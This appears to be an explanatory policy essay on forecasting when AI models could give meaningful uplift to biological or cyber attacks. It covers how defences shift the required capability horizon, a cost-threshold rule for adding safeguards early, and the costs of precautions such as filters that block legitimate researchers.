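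Physical stages may not follow the trend. Better advice doesn't make cells grow faster or give anyone access to a laboratory or a controlled material. Assessors can't fit a trend to these stages because they have only one large laboratory trial, which used models from a single summer. They can extrapolate the computer-based stages and calculate the overall chance of success under two assumptions about the physical ones. Suppose the computer-based stages together rise from a 10% to an 80% chance of success, while the physical stages start at 5%. The overall chance rises from 0.5% to 4% if the physical stages stay the same, and to 8% if better advice doubles their chance of success. Another laboratory trial with newer models would help show which assumption is closer to the truth.

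Safeguards also separate the date when a model can help from the date when most people can get that help. Tests usually measure a model without safeguards, so they estimate the first date. The second could come much later if safeguards work well, or soon afterwards if someone releases an equally capable open-weight model.

Better defences can raise the horizon an attack requires as models improve. Suppose an attack currently requires a horizon 16 times as long as the best model's, and models' horizons double every four months. If the required horizon stayed fixed, models would reach it in 16 months. If better defences doubled it every year, models would close the gap by two doublings a year instead of three, and would reach it in 24 months. If defences doubled it every four months, models would never reach it. An assessor who assumes fixed defences will therefore forecast too early a date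 if defenders respond, though many organisations may not.

### Acting before the crossing is proven

Proving uplift takes time, and models improve in the meantime. The laboratory trial ran in the summer of 2025, and its results appeared about six months later, in February 2026. If horizons double every four months, they grow almost threefold in six months. A developer that waits for a trial to prove uplift may therefore learn that a model was dangerous only after a much more capable one is in use. Waiting for a biological attack would be worse, because even one could cause enormous harm.

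The decision also depends on which mistake costs more. Suppose it costs C to add safeguards that prove unnecessary and H to leave out safeguards that prove necessary. If p is the chance that the model has reached the dangerous level, adding safeguards is the cheaper choice on average when:

p > C / (C + H)

If leaving out necessary safeguards is nine times as bad as adding unnecessary ones, a developer should add safeguards once the chance that they are needed exceeds 10%. "We can't rule it out" can then be enough reason to act, provided the developer means that the chance is considerable and not just above zero.

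The main argument against early action is that this rule can be used to justify almost anything. Nobody knows H for a biological attack to within a factor of ten. If an assessor makes it 999 times as large as C, the threshold for action falls to a 0.1% chance, which few forecasters can distinguish from zero. Precautions can also become permanent. Each new model is usually more capable than the last, so a company that could not rule out danger for one will find it even harder for its successors. Outsiders can rarely check the decision because developers withhold much of the evidence, partly for good security reasons and partly for commercial ones.

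Filters that block dangerous biology will sometimes block legitimate researchers, and limits on hacking abilities can deprive defenders of help. AISI notes that defenders have reported significant advances in using recent models to find software flaws. Restricting a proprietary model also does less to stop attackers if an open-weight model offers the same help.

These objections apply to some precautions much more than others. In response to Zero Energy, the NCSC told organisations to take unnecessary systems off the internet, fix flaws within hours and keep tested backups. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports that Haigh acknowledged none of this advice is new. The advice also protects against human attackers, so it would be worthwhile even if the forecasts about AI were wrong.

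Restricting a model's users is more burdensome and should require better evidence. A developer can make an early restriction easier to defend by stating in advance which trial result would lead it to lift the restriction. Open-weight releases justify the most caution, because a developer can relax a safeguard that proves unnecessary but can't recall a model once people have downloaded it.
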